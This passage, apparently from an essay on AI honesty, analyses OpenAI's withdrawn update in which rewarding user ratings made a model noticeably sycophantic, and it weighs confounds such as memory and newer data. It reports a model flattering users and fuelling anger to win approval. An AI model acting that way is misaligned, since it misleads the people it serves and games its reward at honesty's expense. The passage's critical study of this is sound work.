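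The tests before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results. User approval influenced both the training reward and the release decision, so the same bias could affect both.

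OpenAI shifted the reward towards users' ratings, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, so OpenAI withdrew the update. This is what one would expect if rewarding approval makes a model less honest. The evidence also comes from a widely used product, whereas most of the controlled experiments use small models.

The episode cannot prove that the ratings were responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reversed them together. Memory or the newer data might have caused part of the shift, and OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI's account includes no sycophancy scores from before and after the update, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment. Much of the behaviour it lists, such as fuelling anger, can also occur without a false statement. To isolate the effect of the ratings on honesty, OpenAI would have to train the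 same model with and without them, keep everything else fixed, and compare how often each version endorses claims that it can identify as false.
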